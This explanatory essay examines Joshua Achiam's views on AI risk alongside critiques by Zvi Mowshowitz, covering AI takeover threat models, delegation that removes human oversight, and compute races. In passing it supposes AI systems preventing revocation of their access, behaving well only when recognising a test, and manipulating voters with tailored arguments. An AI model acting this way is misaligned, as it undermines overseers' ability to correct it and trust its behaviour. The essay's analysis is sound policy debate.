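In April 2023 the entrepreneur Joshua Browder announced that he had handed over his personal finances to GPT-4, giving an AI agent access to his bank account, credit report and email. He said he was $217.85 better off so far. Achiam took this as a reason to think AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity in a fight over resources. "There just isn't a competition," he wrote, because people were giving AI what it needed and conditions favoured "enthusiastic collaboration". He still thought extinction through accidents or human evil was plausible.

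Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. Browder wants his agent to get him more money, and everyone else who has an agent will want the same. The agents will compete with each other on behalf of their owners, even if none of them steals from its own owner. Mowshowitz also asked why we should expect the AIs to collaborate. If they all collaborated fully, the result might look a lot like a joint takeover.

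He developed this point in a later podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, where he argued that a 95 percent chance of successful alignment leaves at least a 5 percent chance of doom. The chance could be higher because obedient superintelligences that compete for resources could still leave people outcompeted and powerless. If that happened in a tenth of the worlds where alignment succeeds, for instance, the total chance of doom would be 14.5 percent.

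Achiam's argument weakens one motive for violence, because an AI has less reason to seize what people willingly give it. But a person who grants an AI access to a bank account can revoke that access. An AI trying to finish its task might then have a reason to prevent that, which is the problem instrumental convergence describes. And people who become powerless by giving everything away are no better off for having avoided a fight.

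### The dispute with Yudkowsky and Ngo

Because Yudkowsky was nearly certain of doom, he called in his March 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He later explained that this should apply even if the data centre was in a nuclear-armed country that had not signed the agreement to halt training.

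On March 29 Achiam wrote that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". He described the airstrike proposal as a direct call for violence and said it was no longer appropriate to take Yudkowsky seriously, "even as a charismatic fanfiction author". He also denied that Yudkowsky had founded the field of alignment.

Richard Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI at the time, told Achiam that he was misunderstanding how people discuss policy. Ngo argued that everyone who wants the police to arrest criminals accepts some use of force, but that advocating a law or a treaty isn't advocating violence. He warned that describing the proposal as a call for violence spread the idea Achiam wanted to suppress. Achiam disagreed, because he thought the message changed when someone told people that AI researchers were going to kill their children and that violence was acceptable to stop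 them.

Ngo was right that Yudkowsky had called only for states to enforce an agreement, which is very different from a person attacking a researcher. But Achiam's fear was partly about how a frightened reader might react, and such a reader may not respect that distinction. Yudkowsky's proposal was also more extreme than the comparison with the police suggests, because countries rarely enforce treaties by bombing one another, least of all when the target has nuclear weapons.

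Achiam added that almost all of Yudkowsky's technical predictions over 20 years had been wrong. Mowshowitz disagreed and asked two AI models to assess them, and both leaned towards "mostly true". One of Mowshowitz's readers then asked Claude, one of the two models, the same question about Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the claims made for modern AI. Claude rated Marcus's predictions "mostly true" as well.

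## Why does he say society is unprepared, and what would he do about it?

Achiam thinks extinction is unlikely, but he doesn't think people are ready for AI. In a thread from around the start of 2025, he called it "extremely strange" that more people didn't know about, care about or fully believe in the changes it would probably bring this decade and for the rest of the century. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thought people hadn't grasped how radically AI would upset assumptions about politics, markets, health, work and even emotional relationships. He expected the prices of goods and labour to shift first. Companies would then have to rethink their strategies, and people would eventually have to rethink what gives their lives purpose. "It will not be an easy century," he wrote. He thought AI could bring unimaginable joy and prosperity, but that people might fail to get it right.

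When a discovery makes something cheaper to produce, firms that keep using the old method have to adapt or go out of business. Economists call this creative destruction. At the OpenAI event in February 2026, Achiam said he wasn't sure it would work well if AI changed many industries very quickly, so he wanted governments to expand social safety nets or create new kinds.

It's hard to know who will need one. Achiam said IBM's share price had apparently fallen by about 10 percent on talk that an AI product could write COBOL, an old programming language that many financial systems still depend on. IBM has a lot of COBOL experts, so investors expected it to lose business. Achiam thought it might gain business instead, because its experts, whom clients already trust, could use the same tool to do more.

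### Why AI wouldn't need to seize power

On April 28, 2023, Achiam criticised a common assumption among AI safety researchers that AI will try to take power and resources from people, by stealth or by force, and that people need to stop it. He said that AI "won't have to take what it is given freely."

*Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* quotes his argument that companies want AI that can handle increasingly complex decisions with little or no human oversight, because checking every decision takes time and money. Developers who offer such AI will do better than those who don't, so AI will gain influence through ordinary purchases, even if it never seeks any. Achiam concluded that a safety strategy that relies on AI never getting power, influence or resources is "dead on arrival".

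Mowshowitz agrees that this would be extremely hard to avoid. Once AI does a task better than people, he argues, people, companies and countries that refuse to hand it over will fall behind. He sees two ways to keep AI from getting power: prevent anyone from creating it, or bar people from giving it power and make the ban last. Achiam instead proposed assuming that AI will get power and making its decisions reliable.

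### How to limit an AI's financial decisions

Achiam asked how people could get AI to make financial decisions without creating "massive wipeout risks". He didn't work the example through, but a simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a company tells an AI to invest its reserves for the highest average return. The AI finds a bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the money and a 40 percent chance of losing it all. On average, each dollar becomes $1.20, so the AI stakes everything, and does so again whenever it wins. After five rounds, the average result is about two and a half times the original sum, but the company has a 92 percent chance of being left with nothing.

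The AI did exactly what the company asked and never sought power, so a system that watched for power-seeking wouldn't have raised an alarm. This supports Achiam's claim that developers need detailed knowledge of the decisions an AI will make. He called high-level questions such as how to detect power-seeking "useless by comparison".

The company could add a rule against the AI putting more than 2 percent of the reserves into one investment. Five total losses in a row would then cost it less than 10 percent. But someone who knows finance would notice that fifty investments of 2 percent each could all collapse when interest rates rise, so the company would also have to limit how much the AI could lose from any single cause. Achiam wanted developers to build datasets, models of how each process works and limits on outcomes, and turn these into training objectives. For finance, the data could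 include past market crashes, and developers could penalise the AI in training whenever it broke a limit.

He wanted people to do this in every domain. He also asked how to limit the resources an AI can spend on its own computing power and retraining, which is a question about power-seeking. So the high-level question is more useful than he suggested, especially where nobody has written detailed rules yet.

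Mowshowitz objects that Achiam's plan seems to need a separate AI for each well-defined task. He says buyers want general agents that can take a vague instruction and advance someone's interests. He also doubts that developers know how to make an AI that is clever enough for the work and still follows its training when it finds a more effective option.

A general agent can still follow specific rules, just as an employee who does many kinds of work must obey trading rules when they trade. But those rules work partly because regulators punish firms that break them. In the example above, a company that let its AI gamble would have a 60 percent chance of doubling its money in the first round and looking better run than a careful rival. If the market rewards companies for removing oversight, as Achiam argued, it will also reward some of them for loosening a specification. His plan therefore needs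 someone to enforce the limits, but in the April 2023 thread he spoke only about what developers should build.

### What if AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them?

In the August 2026 interview, Achiam and Jaffee discussed state-sponsored hacking and what happens when AI finds security flaws faster than people can patch them. After a flaw is found, the people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers, have to confirm that it is real, write a repair and check that the repair doesn't break anything else. Every user then has to install it. If AI speeds up the search much more than the repairs, the number of known but unrepaired flaws grows.

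Suppose AI helps people find 1,000 flaws a month in a set of programs, and the maintainers can repair 300. After a year, 8,400 known flaws would still need repairs. AI can help write repairs too, so the backlog might be smaller.

Large companies sometimes keep up better because they employ people to do this work. Microsoft has issued monthly security updates since 2003, but customers still have to install them.

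A backlog doesn't necessarily lead to many more attacks, since attackers ignore most flaws. But if they exploited a steady 1 percent, say, doubling the number of flaws would double the number exploited.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, but mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. This gives some reason for calm, because security staff already know the basic defences against many of those methods, such as installing updates promptly and asking users for a second proof of identity at login.

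If the agency was right, much of the danger doesn't require a new kind of defence. That fits Achiam's broader complaint that society is unprepared, because many organisations know what to do and haven't done it. Installing updates promptly also becomes harder as their number grows. And updates can't protect against a flaw the maintainers don't know about, and a government that finds one might prefer to exploit it quietly.

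### Computing power and national strategy

Achiam's other security warning was about computing power. At the February 2026 event he pointed out that AI often answers a hard question better if it can think for longer, although this doesn't help with a question about the weather. Longer thinking takes more computing power. He said that a chess program that looks ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that looks only five ahead. Similarly, a country with much more computing power than its rival could probably work out better strategies and carry them out more successfully.

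Countries therefore have a reason to match their rivals' computing power or exceed it, which Achiam called "overmatch". But if one country pulls far ahead, others may feel threatened. He compared this to the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to learn how to deter a nuclear attack and how to calm a crisis before it became a war. He wanted similar research on AI, so that governments have an "off-ramp" wherever computing power creates a risk of escalation.

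His chess comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every possibility examines about 35 times as many positions for each extra move it looks ahead. Five extra moves would take about 50 million times as much computing. Good programs skip most of the possibilities and need far less, but doubling their computing power still doesn't come close to doubling how far ahead they look. International politics also differs from chess because governments hide information, and two governments can often both gain by cooperating.

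Escalation could still happen even if the advantage isn't real, because a government that believes a rival's data centres will let it win every future contest may act before they are finished. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a data centre is for, since the same chips can be used to plan a military campaign or help design a drug. Research on off-ramps is therefore worthwhile even if Achiam has overestimated how much computing power helps a strategist.

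### Would ordinary engineering practice be enough?

Achiam's earliest remedy was for AI developers to adopt the safety practices common in other engineering professions. On March 14, 2021, he wrote that if they did, "we'll get there". He thought that very smart people were making one of the dumbest mistakes ever by rejecting these practices.

One such practice is failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use in the car and aerospace industries. They list the ways a part could fail, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores to get a rough order of priority. A rare, severe and well-hidden fault might score 9 × 2 × 8 = 144, and a common but minor one 4 × 6 × 2 = 48. Because the engineers write down their reasoning, other people can challenge it. Achiam wanted AI developers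 to make their hazard analysis equally easy to inspect.

Mowshowitz agrees that these practices are necessary and better than what AI companies do now. He says some major labs fall well short of them, and that many people oppose any law requiring them. But he strongly disagrees that the practices would be enough, because AI could cause harm in far more ways than earlier technologies. He thinks they might help most by revealing a problem serious enough to make developers stop.

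The scoring method is hard to apply to AI more capable than people. Engineers estimate how often a part fails from long records of similar parts, and nobody has such records for these systems. Engineers also assume that a part will behave in use as it did in testing, but an AI could behave well only because it recognises the test. If AI develops gradually, weaker systems could provide useful records, so part of this disagreement comes from the earlier one about speed.

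Ordinary practice also can't prevent every failure. A bank that stops 99 percent of attempted thefts may be doing well because it can survive an occasional loss, but the same success rate wouldn't be good enough against accidents that could kill billions of people.

### Who decides what the specification should contain?

On December 31, 2022, Achiam complained that almost nobody working on AGI alignment wanted to "write a damn specification", a written statement of what an AI should and should not do. He thought writing one might be the most important task. By December 10, 2023, he was more hopeful, and mentioned a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark and the research programme of David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. Mowshowitz was also glad that people were trying, but had no idea how their specifications could solve all the problems he had raised.

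A specification must include some view of what people value. In July 2023, Achiam wrote that many alignment researchers lived unusual lives and paid too little attention to the range of human values. He expected them to answer that they first had to stop AI from killing everyone and could discuss culture later. He called this the "ultimate cop out", because he didn't see how they could aim AI at human values without trying to understand those values.

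Mowshowitz replied that people could learn how to make an AI follow a chosen set of values before deciding which values to choose. He also feared that a well-meant but mistaken specification could become permanent and destroy nearly everything worth having. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is an old proposal for avoiding this, in which an AI would work out what people would collectively want if they knew more and had longer to think. Mowshowitz would accept that but isn't confident in it. For now he wants to make sure people stay alive and in control, so they can choose later.

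He is right that the two problems are partly separate. A developer can test whether a model reliably follows a rule without first settling what all the rules should be. But "people stay in control" is itself a specification, and a vague one. If an AI persuades most voters to support a policy by giving each a different, carefully chosen argument, someone has to decide whether those voters are still in control. Achiam had asked researchers this kind of question himself, about which influences on people's opinions they considered legitimate.

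By 2026 he wanted the public to help answer such questions. At the February event he described a process in which people would tell one another which outcomes they felt good or bad about, gradually turn their answers into specifications everyone agreed on, and build these into the technology. People rarely all agree, so some group would have to decide when there was enough agreement. In April 2026, at another event with Altman and Achiam, OpenAI presented a company blueprint as an invitation to a wider public debate. The blueprint gives people something specific to criticise, but it also lets the company choose where the debate starts.

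Achiam's other answer was wide access to AI, along with the knowledge to use it well. He called this a critical part of resilience, meaning society's ability to do well when its circumstances change. If only a few firms can use a new tool, their competitors' workers may lose their jobs without a chance to adapt. But wide access also helps attackers, because thieves can use the same AI that helps maintainers find flaws. That makes security practice more urgent. Wide access also speeds up the transfer of decisions to AI that Achiam described in 2023.

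### Did working at OpenAI make his warnings less credible?

Achiam held a valuable stake in OpenAI, and none of his proposed remedies would have required the company to stop building more capable systems. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and it would profit from the customers that wide access would bring. Even a good specification could help its sales, since businesses want AI that behaves predictably. Achiam wrote in August 2022 that there was no clear distinction yet between alignment work and work that makes AI more capable, and in March 2024 he said this was still true. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction is mostly clear, though he agrees that most current alignment work does both.

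OpenAI, Achiam's employer, changed the emphasis of his warning in its written summary of the February event. Achiam had said that a race for computing power could threaten other countries, and had asked for research on how to de-escalate. The summary leaves out ways to de-escalate and presents the rivalry as a reason to invest in computing power, "as a foundation of national power and global stability".

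Achiam, however, took part in internal discussions, closed to outsiders, about how OpenAI's technology would appear in the world. But such access can depend on discretion. In June 2024, during a debate about whether employees of AI companies should have a right to warn the public, he wrote that product staff wouldn't invite someone to sensitive meetings if that person threatened to sink a launch or criticise it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this didn't have to be true, because colleagues had asked for her ethical concerns about launches even though they knew she might delay them. If Achiam was right about his own workplace, the best-informed employees there were under pressure not to speak out.

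His employer's interest gives readers a reason to be wary when he recommends wider access to AI, but hardly any reason to doubt him when he says that customers want AI with less oversight, which is awkward for someone at an AI company to point out. A warning about AI's power can also work as advertising, but outsiders can check some of his warnings. For example, anyone can look in public databases of software flaws to see whether the number recorded each year is rising.
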